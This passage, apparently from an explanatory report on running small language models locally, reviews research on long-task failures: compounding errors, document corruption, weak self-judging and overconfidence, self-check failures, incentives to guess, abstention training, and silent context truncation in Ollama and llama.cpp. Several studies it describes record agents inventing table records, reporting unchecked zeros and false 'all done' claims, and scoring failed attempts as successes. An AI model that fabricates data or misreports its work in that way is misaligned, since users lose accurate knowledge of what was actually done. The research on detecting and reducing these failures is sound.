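Sinha and colleagues also scored each addition separately, giving credit for a correct addition even when the previous total was wrong. This accuracy fell as well, so the models were getting worse at the individual step. The text in front of the model was growing longer and contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these two causes, the researchers edited the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

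Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history was fully correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but less accurate when it contained errors. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were equally accurate at turn 100 however many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

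Asking the models to recheck their totals on every turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy collapsed. The Qwen thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors in the checks. Deleting older turns helped, but only because the latest total contained everything the model needed to continue. By contrast, an agent that deleted its record of the first 20 invoices it had entered might enter them again.

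*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) followed this up with a task much closer to bookkeeping. It tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, stored at about 4 bits per parameter and run locally with thinking turned off. The models processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy the record's code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead.

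The 8-billion-parameter model kept a perfect count for all 8,000 steps of its 20 runs, but it became worse at telling new records from duplicates. It wrongly reported a new record as a duplicate once in 3,860 chances in the first half of the runs and 39 times in 3,740 in the second half. In the bookkeeper's job, each of these errors could leave an invoice out of the spreadsheet, even if the model's count of processed invoices stayed accurate.

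The count was easy to disrupt. When Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier replies, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. A reminder of the true count before every message corrected the count within two steps. Irrelevant text before each message also made the count fail in all 20 full-length runs, but it had little effect on the additions. In a shorter version of this test, repeating the true count before every message prevented all counting errors. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable, and in 5 of 15 runs the count was never right again.

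Larger models generally did better, though not consistently. In the runs without added text, the count failed in 14 of 20 runs for the 4-billion-parameter model, in none for the 8- and 14-billion models, and in two for the 32-billion model. The task is artificial, and Serval's own program supplied the reminders, so the result applies only where a harness can find the true state itself, as it could for invoices by counting the rows in the spreadsheet.

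Errors also cluster in ordinary agent work, at least among large models. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs on programming, computer-use and science tasks. In the programming tasks, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In the computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

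These figures rule out independent steps, but they don't show that one error causes the next. Errors would also cluster if some tasks were harder than others, which is also why averages over tasks of mixed difficulty depart from p^n. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues is better evidence of cause, because they changed only the earlier answers in the model's history.

Clustering also makes error-free runs more common. With the programming figures, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, 25% of 28-step runs would contain none. With clustering, about 43% would be error-free. But the runs that do go wrong tend to contain several errors, so a user might see many perfect results and then one that is badly wrong.

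After a first mistake, the agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. Recovery was more common in programming (72%) than in computer use (19%). Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback, since failing tests and error messages reveal mistakes that the agent's own reasoning missed. In the formula, d therefore depends on the task as well as the model. The record of a failed run often gave little sign of the failure, as the last step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of the failed programming and computer-use runs.

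### What these errors look like in office tasks

Some failures on long tasks have causes other than a build-up of small errors. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of agents working with files, spreadsheets and databases, 30 for each of three models on each of ten tasks. The smallest model, IBM's Granite 4 Small, has 32 billion parameters, which is above the usual limit for a small model. The other two, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, have 400 billion and 671 billion.

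In one task, the agent had to count the customers in a data file and calculate their average age. Granite failed all 30 attempts because it read the file and estimated the answers instead of writing a few lines of code to compute them. DeepSeek used code and succeeded every time. Granite's error was its choice of method, so carrying out the remaining steps perfectly would not have helped.

Roig found several other errors that would leave a normal-looking file behind:

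- Granite sometimes failed to open the data files with its database tool, created tables with a few invented records and calculated its answers from those.
- When it could not find the column for a region, it sometimes dropped the region from the query and gave the total for all regions.
- It guessed that a region's code was "SW", got a result of zero because no such code existed, and reported the zero without checking it.
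- DeepSeek sometimes could not find the company named in the request and used the figures for a company with a similar name.

Some failures were easy to see. In one run, Granite left out the closing bracket of a tool call, received an error message and failed 19 more times to correct it before the harness stopped the run. But a query for the wrong region runs normally, so the agent may have no error message to act on.

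DeepSeek made mistakes too, but it more often checked a suspicious zero or corrected code that had failed. Roig considers this ability to recover the main reason for its higher score. Size can't explain the score, because the earlier DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture as V3.1 but scored 59.4% on the full test, compared with 92.2% for V3.1. Clear instructions also made a large difference. Granite succeeded in 13 of 30 attempts at one database task, and in all 30 when the instructions included looking up the table and column names first.

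### Damage that stays in the file

An error can also persist in the document the agent is editing. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft Research measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes, subtitles and program code.

The benchmark uses pairs of edits that cancel out. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges those files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end with the original ledger, so the researchers don't need a correct answer for each edit. A program compares the contents of the result with the original, ignoring harmless differences such as 200 grams written as 0.2 kilograms. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits. A model that left the document unchanged would also score well,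 so the researchers checked that the models attempted the edits.

Over 20 edits, the 19 models lost an average of 50% of the content, and the three best lost about 25%. None of the models is known to be small, and GPT OSS 120B, one of the weakest, has about 120 billion parameters.

The table compares five models with a version of the simple formula in which every round trip destroys the same share of what is left.

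| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | Predicted after 20 edits | Observed after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 73.1% | 4% | 19.2% |

All five models did better than predicted, but by different amounts. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20. A short test therefore gives only a rough idea of how a model will do over a long series of edits.

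Sudden drops accounted for about 80% or more of the total damage. Documents often came through one round trip almost unchanged and then lost 10 points or more in the next. GPT 5.4 had at least one such drop in 55% of its 20-edit series, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38%. A user who found the first few edits correct could easily miss a later edit that did most of the damage.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly changed it. If small models also mostly delete content, counting the rows before and after each edit would catch much of the damage. It would not catch an altered amount, because the number of rows would still be right.

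Every edit took place in a new conversation, so errors carried over only through the file, and self-conditioning through the chat history can't explain these results. Starting a new chat removes the model's earlier mistakes from its context, but if the spreadsheet already contains a wrong amount, the model still works from it.

Tools did not prevent the damage. When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a basic harness for reading files, writing files and running code, the models' final scores fell by an average of 6 points. A better harness might have helped, since the models often rewrote the text of files instead of using code to make precise changes. The damage also depended on the kind of document, since 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly.

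Longer documents degraded more, and the difference grew with each edit. After two edits, GPT 5.4 had kept 97.3% of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1% of documents of about 10,000. After 20 edits, it had kept 91.4% of the short documents and 59.9% of the long ones.

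## Why do small models miss their own errors or leave them out?

A small model may give a false report because it can't tell that its work is wrong, or because it leaves out evidence of the failure that is already in its text. A bookkeeper using the model would read "all 40 invoices are done" in both cases, but the remedies differ. A model that can't recognize its errors needs outside help, while one that leaves them out may only need a better instruction or different training.

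Small models miss some of their errors and leave others out of their reports. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, every model had the tool's error in its context, and the evidence contract almost eliminated false reports. The contract added no information about the error, so the models already had what they needed to report it honestly. Many errors on long tasks are harder to see. For example, a wrong amount in row 12 produces no error message, so the model has to find it unaided.

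### Finding a solution and recognizing one

*Blind Spots*, by Suvarna and colleagues, tests directly whether small models can judge finished work. It compares two models with 9 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B and its offshoot Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion. Each model made 32 attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and in TBLite, an easier set of 100 command-line tasks. Every attempt started from a fresh copy of the environment, and a test program graded the result.

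Extra attempts helped the small models most. On TBLite, Tmax-9B succeeded on 55.1% of single attempts and GLM-5.2 on 72.8%, a gap of 17.7 points. When tasks counted as solved if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, the scores rose to 84.0% and 92.0%, and the gap shrank to 8 points. On the harder Terminal-Bench tasks, Tmax-9B needed 32 attempts to reach 61.8%, about the same as GLM-5.2's score with one attempt.

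A user with 32 results still has to know which one is right, so Suvarna and colleagues asked all three models to judge the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task. Each judge read a log of the commands and their output, without the agent's private reasoning, and scored each attempt from 0 (certainly failed) to 1 (certainly succeeded). The researchers told the judges not to trust the agent's own claims of success. The attempt with the highest score became the judge's pick.

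On TBLite, a random pick would be correct 42.0% of the time. A perfect judge would reach 85.0%, since on the other 15% of tasks all 32 attempts were wrong. The researchers measured how much of the distance between these two figures each judge covered:

gain recovered = (judge's success rate − random success rate) / (perfect success rate − random success rate)

For Qwen3.5-9B, this is (54.2 − 42.0) / (85.0 − 42.0), or 28%.

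| | Random pick | Qwen3.5-9B as judge | Tmax-9B as judge | GLM-5.2 as judge | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct picks, TBLite | 42.0% | 54.2% | 55.4% | 64.6% | 85.0% |
| Correct picks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 21.6% | 35.8% | 37.2% | 44.0% | 56.2% |
| Gain recovered, TBLite | 0% | 28% | 31% | 53% | 100% |
| Gain recovered, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0% | 41% | 45% | 65% | 100% |

Qwen3.5-9B seems to be a weak judge in general, rather than just too lenient with its own work. On TBLite, it recovered 28% of the gain when judging its own attempts and 31% when judging GLM-5.2's. The size of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the small models is less certain. When the judges read GLM-5.2's attempts at the Terminal-Bench tasks, GLM-5.2 recovered 52% of the gain and the small models recovered 44% and 47%.

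The mlflow-register task shows how bad the judging can be. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one of its 32 attempts. As a judge, it scored 31 of them as successes, and its pick was correct 3% of the time, no better than chance. GLM-5.2 read the same 32 logs and picked the correct attempt every time, so the logs contained enough evidence, but the small model could not use it.

The judges could not open the files or run tests, and the researchers cut the middle out of very long logs. A small model with tools might judge better. Choosing the best of 32 attempts also differs from deciding whether a single attempt failed, because a judge could choose correctly every time and still call all 32 successful.

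Suvarna and colleagues also used GPT-5 to sort the failed attempts by type. Weak checking, repeated steps and departures from the instructions were among the most common problems for all three models, but the small models had each of them more often than the large one.

### How to score a model's confidence

Before each task, the researchers asked each of the three models to estimate its chance of success. All three overestimated it. On TBLite, the average forecast exceeded the actual success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On Terminal-Bench, the differences were 15, 24 and 41 points.

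Overconfidence is one kind of poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if jobs succeed about as often as it predicts, so that about 70% of the jobs to which it gives a 70% chance of success do succeed. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell jobs that will succeed from jobs that will fail. It is the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

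AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose four models each do ten invoice jobs, and each gets six right:

| Stated chance of success | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
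| 90% on every job | 30 points | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on every job | 0 points | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% on the six successes, 85% on the four failures | 31 points | 0.29 | 1 |
| 90% on the six successes, 15% on the four failures | 0 points | 0.015 | 1 |

The Brier score in the first row is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33. The model in the second row is not overconfident, but its forecasts are useless for finding the four bad spreadsheets. The model in the third row is badly overconfident, but a harness that flagged every job with a forecast below 90% would catch all four. Overconfidence is therefore fairly easy to correct if the forecasts rank good jobs above bad ones. A poor ranking is a much bigger problem because adjusting the numbers won't separate the good jobs from the bad.

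On TBLite, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, while the two small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Some of the error was unavoidable because the models were given only the task description and had no access to the environment, but GLM-5.2 worked under the same conditions.

On one task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 made the same forecast and succeeded 26 times. On mlflow-register, Qwen3.5-9B forecast only an 18% chance before it started, then scored nearly all of its failed attempts as successes. A model's forecast can therefore disagree with its later verdict, and on this task the forecast was more useful.

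Training probably causes some of the overconfidence. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9.3 points higher on average, while accuracy had hardly changed. AUROC, measured after a standard correction to the probabilities, moved by less than 0.02. The stated probabilities had become inflated but stayed in nearly the same order, much as in the third row of the table.

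Size is only a rough guide to how well a model judges its own answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better at this than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was not as reliable as the larger Qwen.

### When a second look makes things worse

A harness can ask the model to check its answer before finishing. This seems harmless, but a check can also spoil a correct answer. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that the check fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. The check then changes accuracy by

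(1 − a)f − ab

If a model gets 90% of its answers right, and a self-check fixes half of the wrong ones but breaks 10% of the right ones, the check gains 5 points and loses 9, so accuracy falls to 86%. At this starting accuracy, the check helps only if it breaks right answers at less than a ninth of the rate at which it fixes wrong ones. A careless check therefore does more harm to a model that is usually right. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result, that self-checking is certain to improve a model's reasoning if its checking errors stay within suitable bounds.

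Small models often fail to meet this condition. In *SIEVE* (2026), Kim tested six Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. A simple self-check did not improve any model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 15.5 points. Qwen3.5-9B and one small Gemma model had smaller losses that could have been chance. Self-checking seemed to help the Gemma models on short programming problems, but those gains could also have been chance.

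Kim also used a more capable outside model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, as the checker. In the first round of checking, it wrongly rejected between 0% and 14.4% of the correct maths answers, depending on which model wrote them. It also accepted up to 89.5% of the wrong answers from Gemma models. A stronger checker therefore doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught, at least when it is given only another model's answer.

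These results are consistent with work from 2023, cited by Suvarna and colleagues, which found that models often could not verify or correct their own reasoning without an outside signal. In 2024, *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, by Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, reached the conclusion in its title after examining models of up to 13 billion parameters. *T1* (2025) found that small models had particular trouble checking calculations and facts, even after learning from larger checkers.

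Self-checks may fail partly because the written working is a poor guide to the answer. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) examined 10,734 step-by-step solutions to maths problems, science questions and questions that required combining several facts. The solutions came from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one illustration, a model works out 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2, but writes 12 as the result. The answer is right, although the method would give 16.

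Advani had three larger models score each step of a solution as 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly flawed or 0 for wrong, and counted a solution as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this measure, 50% of Mistral-7B's correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's. These shares depend on the 0.8 cutoff, which a four-step solution with one wrong step misses, and on the judges, whose agreement was good but far from perfect.

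Asking the models to critique their reasoning lowered the average step score by about 0.14 standard deviations, and asking them to verify each step had a similar effect. Advani suggests that the models produced text that resembled a critique without examining the work. Supplying the relevant facts raised the score by about 0.4 standard deviations on average. This is a best case, because the models received exactly the right material, which a search on a laptop would not always find.

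Small models can also learn to check better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained only to judge the correctness of their own solutions went on to solve problems about as well as models trained directly to solve them. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did better on all six tests when trained to judge solutions than when trained to produce them. So part of the weakness comes from how developers train small models, and might be avoidable.

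### Is there a limit on what a model can check?

A more pessimistic explanation is that some checks need more computation than a language model can perform. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base this on the fact that a model does a fixed amount of arithmetic on a text of a given length, however hard the question is. On their system, Llama-3.2-3B performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token input, whether it asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra puzzle. They estimate the number of operations as roughly N² × d, where N is the number of tokens and d is the number of values that represent each token.

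The Sikkas combine this with a 1965 theorem, which proves that some problems can't be solved in less than a certain amount of computing time. They conclude that a model will inevitably fail at tasks whose required computing time grows faster than its own, for example with the cube of the input size. The same applies to checking answers. A program would have to compare a route through 20 cities with nearly 10^17 others to confirm by brute force that it is the shortest. A second model has the same kind of limit as the first, so the Sikkas argue that it can't reliably check the first one's work.

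The weak point is that this budget covers only one pass through the model, which produces one token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working makes 10,000 passes and can read its earlier results during each one. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory, describes a proof that a model with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only a restricted class of problems in one pass, roughly those that a fixed number of parallel stages can solve.

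Written reasoning removes much of this restriction. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that suitable models can solve any polynomial-time problem if they write out enough intermediate steps. That includes tasks whose computation grows with the cube of their size, so the Sikkas' theorem is too strong as a claim about models that reason at length.

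The Sikkas doubt that reasoning helps, because every step has the same limited budget and the number of reasoning tokens is far too small for many tasks. The second point matters in practice on a laptop, where memory is limited and each token takes time, but a user can change how long a model may reason.

Tools further extend what a model can compute. Qiao and colleagues prove that a single model with finite precision can't do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length, even with written reasoning. They also prove that an agent with a memory, simple tools and a loop can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. The second proof shows only that such an agent exists for every computation, so a given 9-billion-parameter model may still use its tools incorrectly.

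The Financial Express opinion piece *An LLM that can't tell it has reached its ceiling* defends the Sikkas on this point. It argues that a model can hand a calculation to a program, but must first recognize that it needs to, and that decision happens inside the model. The Granite agent in Roig's experiments made this kind of mistake when it estimated the customers' average age instead of calculating it, although the calculation was easy.

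Most checks in office work also take very little computation, such as comparing 40 invoice numbers with 40 rows. Even with the 20 cities, it is easy to check that a route visits each city and that its length is added up correctly. Proving that no shorter route exists is harder and can be very slow for ordinary programs too. The Sikkas' argument therefore matters for some planning and optimization tasks, but it does not explain the three missing invoices or mlflow-register, where GLM-5.2 found the correct attempt despite having the same kind of limit.

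OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Yet models often answer anyway when they can't solve a problem.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way developers score models encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores none, so guessing is the better choice however unsure the model is. Developers use such scores to train and select models, which favors models that guess.

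Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which agents fix faults in software. An agent that admits it could not find the fault scores zero, the same as an agent whose patch fails the tests.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the tester wants. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

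p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points when t is 0.9. Under ordinary scoring, a model with 40% confidence would gain 0.4 points on average by guessing, but at t = 0.75 it would lose 1.4. A model with 80% confidence should still answer at t = 0.75, because it would gain 0.2 points on average.

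The published version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests it on four frontier models and 4,326 factual questions. The researchers added a simple safeguard that made each model answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the question stated a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models.

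The four models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, though not often enough. Kalai and colleagues found that all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, so the models would have done better by never answering.

The paper separately explains why the errors arise. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and it can't infer an arbitrary fact it has hardly seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. This explanation barely applies to the invoices, since the amounts are in the files.

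The argument about scoring applies only partly to long tasks. If an agent filling in a spreadsheet can't read an amount, a guess might pass, but stopping to report the problem can't. Right-or-wrong grading therefore rewards the agent for submitting something. It doesn't reward a false claim in the closing message, because an agent with a wrong spreadsheet scores zero whatever it writes there.

Training could reward the claim more directly if the person or model giving the score read the message without checking the spreadsheet. Kalai and colleagues do not test this case. The closest evidence here is Moon's finding that preference training makes small models more overconfident, but that finding is about multiple-choice answers, not reports on finished work.

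Scoring also can't explain why models differ so much. Most developers use similar tests, yet Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B had very different rates of false reports in *Failure-Transparent Agents*. Other parts of their training must also matter.

### Telling a small model about the penalty

Moon tested whether writing the scoring rule into the prompt would help, as it might if incentives are the problem. Moon gave 12 versions of the small open models short factual questions and told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below t. At t = 0.75, all 12 scored worse than a model that never answered.

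The models abstained 5.5 percentage points less often when t rose from 0.5 to 0.9, although a higher t should have made them more cautious. When Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain", the average abstention rate at t = 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 still made almost no difference with that line added, so the models were responding to the offered phrase and largely ignoring t.

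To test whether the models ignored the threshold t only because they didn't know their chance of being right, Moon showed them their own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. A model told "70%" should give the answer when t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring t, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two models with about 14 billion parameters did better, at 0.46 and 0.31, but they hardly changed their behavior when they had to judge their own answers.

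*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) used prompts that stated a penalty for errors, and according to Moon's summary, the models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty was. But *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a model's confidence predicts when it will abstain and, in one model, helps cause the decision. The models seem to have their own confidence threshold for abstaining, which a penalty stated in the prompt barely changes.

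An ordinary program can apply the threshold instead of the model. Moon asked each model in a separate chat whether its answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert its response into a probability. The program released the answer only if that probability exceeded t. At t = 0.5, it released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. When forced to answer everything, the models were right 35% to 61% of the time. So the models' judgments of their own answers were somewhat informative, even though the models did not act on the threshold.

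The conversion has to be fitted to the task. When Moon fitted it on one set of questions and applied it to another at t = 0.75, the result in one direction was worse than never answering. So a bookkeeper could not rely on a conversion fitted on trivia questions for invoices.

### Training with the penalty

Stating a penalty in the prompt is a weaker test of the incentive account than using it in training. Early attempts to train with the penalty failed because models learned to abstain equally often at every value of t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure to a detail of the training method.

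The method samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It reinforces the answers that score above the average. Suppose two of four answers are right. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the right answers receive a signal of +1 and the wrong ones −1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the signals are again +1 and −1, and the larger penalty has no effect.

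He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the scores at high targets, while keeping the break-even point at t, to stop the largest penalties from dominating training. They then trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 30,000 maths and general-knowledge questions. Across eight tests, raising the target in the prompt from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%.

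This is good evidence that even a fairly small model can learn to weigh the consequences of an error, and it supports Kalai and colleagues' view that incentives matter. However, the 81% result fell short of the 90% target. The tests also used only questions with a single answer, so nobody yet knows whether the same training would make an agent report, after 80 tool calls, that three invoices are missing.

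*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule of this kind gives a model a reason to abstain when its chance of success is low, but does not ensure that the model knows that chance. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 88% chance on a task that it failed 32 times out of 32, so it would have attempted the task even if it had perfectly followed a rule to abstain below 75%.

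## What fails unseen when a model runs on local hardware?

On a laptop, the harness passes each request to a server program, which loads the model from a file and runs it. Ollama and llama.cpp are widely used, free examples. Either can lose part of a request or reply and still return text that looks normal.

One request in the bookkeeper's invoice job goes through five stages:

1. A template turns the instructions, tool descriptions and earlier messages into a single text.
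2. The server fits that text into the context window, and may cut some of it.
3. The model, whose parameters are rounded to save memory, produces a reply one token at a time.
4. The reply ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a limit.
5. A parser sorts the output into reasoning, tool calls and answer, and the harness reads some or all of them.

A model learns from conversations in a particular layout, with markers where each message begins and ends, and the template has to reproduce that layout. According to Debian's *llama-server* manual page (August 2026), llama.cpp takes the template from the model file unless the user picks another, and it comes with more than 50 alternatives. If the template is wrong or faulty, the model still replies, but it may perform worse or not receive a tool's description correctly. theorydelta's practitioner's post *Ollama disables tool calling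 silently in two independent ways by default* (May 2026) mentions template bugs in Ollama that garbled tool descriptions, but gives no example. Ollama's programmers' reference, *api* (December 2025), lists a debugging option that returns the finished text instead of running the model, so users can check the template's output themselves.

### When the job outgrows the window

Suppose the harness's standing instructions take 300 tokens, the tool descriptions 500 and the bookkeeper's request 100. Each invoice then adds 500 tokens for its contents, two tool calls and a confirmation. After six invoices the conversation has reached 3,900 tokens. A 4,096-token window has 196 tokens left, too few for the seventh invoice. The whole job needs 20,900.

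Ollama usually drops the oldest messages until the rest fits in the context window. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, an undated page from a course on Ollama, reports that it does this without returning an error and keeps system messages (the standing instructions) where it can. A comment in the source code of Ollama 0.5.13, an old release, describes the same rule and adds that Ollama always keeps the latest message.

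In the invoice job, the oldest ordinary message is the bookkeeper's request. Once that request is gone, the model still has its standing instructions and the last few invoices, but not the number 40 or any instruction about duplicates. It might finish the invoices it can see and report that the job is done. It might also enter some of the early ones again, because the record of entering them is gone too.

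Ollama can also truncate the prompt itself. In October 2025, a user reported in *Ollama truncating input prompt context size* that Ollama had cut a 4,339-token prompt because it exceeded a limit of 4,096. The user had set the limit to 8,192 in RAGFlow, the application calling Ollama, but that setting apparently never reached Ollama. The cut removed the instruction, and the model made things up. A December 2024 log entry in the forum thread *OLLAMA and max_tokens etc* shows a 2,527-token prompt cut to 2,048. That user had also tried to raise the limit to 8,192, but used a setting that normally controls the length of the reply.

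Both users found a warning in the server's log. According to FAUN.dev, Ollama logs when it drops whole messages only at the debug level, which is off by default. Neither entry appears in the reply, so someone who watches only the harness sees nothing unusual.

llama.cpp rejects a prompt that is too long. Even so, a harness could miss the error in older versions. When llama.cpp was streaming (sending the reply piece by piece), it returned the web status code for success and put the error in the body of the message. llama.cpp's *server : return HTTP 400 if prompt exceeds context length*, a change from around October 2025, replaced this with an ordinary error code. In the August 2026 manual, the option to discard old text when a reply fills the window is off by default.

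The same invoice job could therefore stop with an error in llama.cpp but continue without its instructions in Ollama. Since at least December 2025, Ollama's "truncate" and "shift" options have controlled whether it cuts or shifts the history when the context window is full. Setting both to false should produce an error, though Ollama's reference mentions one only for "shift".

A short trial won't reveal any of this. In an example from FAUN.dev, two questions about the weather, with one tool and its first result, take up about 217 tokens of a 4,096-token window, leaving 3,879 free.

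### Which window the user actually gets

Default context windows have changed several times, and outdated advice stays online. Ollama's default was 2,048 tokens until version 0.6.7 doubled it to 4,096 in 2025, as tidely noted in *ollama*, a change to the Zed code editor. In May 2026, theorydelta's post still listed the default as 2,048.

Ollama's own undated pages also give different default context lengths. Ollama's *FAQ* gives 4,096 tokens for every machine. Ollama's *Context length* ties the default to graphics memory, with about 4,000 tokens below 24 gigabytes, 32,000 from 24 to 48, and 256,000 above that. The two defaults match for machines with less than 24 gigabytes, which include most laptops. *Context length* recommends at least 64,000 tokens for agents, about 16 times the default on those laptops.

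An older manual from Debian also lists a default context window of 4,096 tokens for llama.cpp. By August 2026, llama.cpp started from the model's maximum and adjusted any settings the user had not specified until everything fitted into memory, with a minimum window of 4,096 tokens. The same command can therefore produce a large window on one computer and a small one on another. Docker's *Configuration options*, also undated, gives a default of 4,096 tokens for models that Docker runs through llama.cpp and the model's maximum for those it runs through vLLM, another server program.

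Changes to the context window setting do not always take effect. One user of an image-reading model got empty output at Ollama's default of 4,096 tokens. Raising the limit through the documented environment variable made no difference, but raising it inside an Ollama session worked.

Running requests in parallel can also reduce the room each one gets. A harness might start four agents at once, each with ten invoices. In llama.cpp 1.0.0, from November 2026, a developer who asked for a window of 16,384 tokens and four parallel requests got four windows of 4,096. If the user doesn't fix the number of requests, the requests share one pool of memory, so the room for a long request may depend on what else is running. llama.cpp's *server : support unified cache across slots* made this the default around November 2025. Ollama instead reserves a full window for each request. According to its FAQ,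 four parallel requests with a 2,000-token window make it reserve 8,000 tokens, which requires more memory.

### Replies that stop early

A model can stop writing because it has finished or because it has run out of room. In August 2026, llama.cpp set no limit on reply length by default, but the prompt and the reply share the context window. After six invoices in the example above, the model would have 196 tokens left for its next message.

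Output that stops early is easier to notice in some formats than in others. If a model is listing 40 invoice numbers as plain text and stops after 31, the list still looks complete. If it is writing JSON, a data format whose brackets have to close, the missing bracket makes the output invalid, and the harness can report an error.

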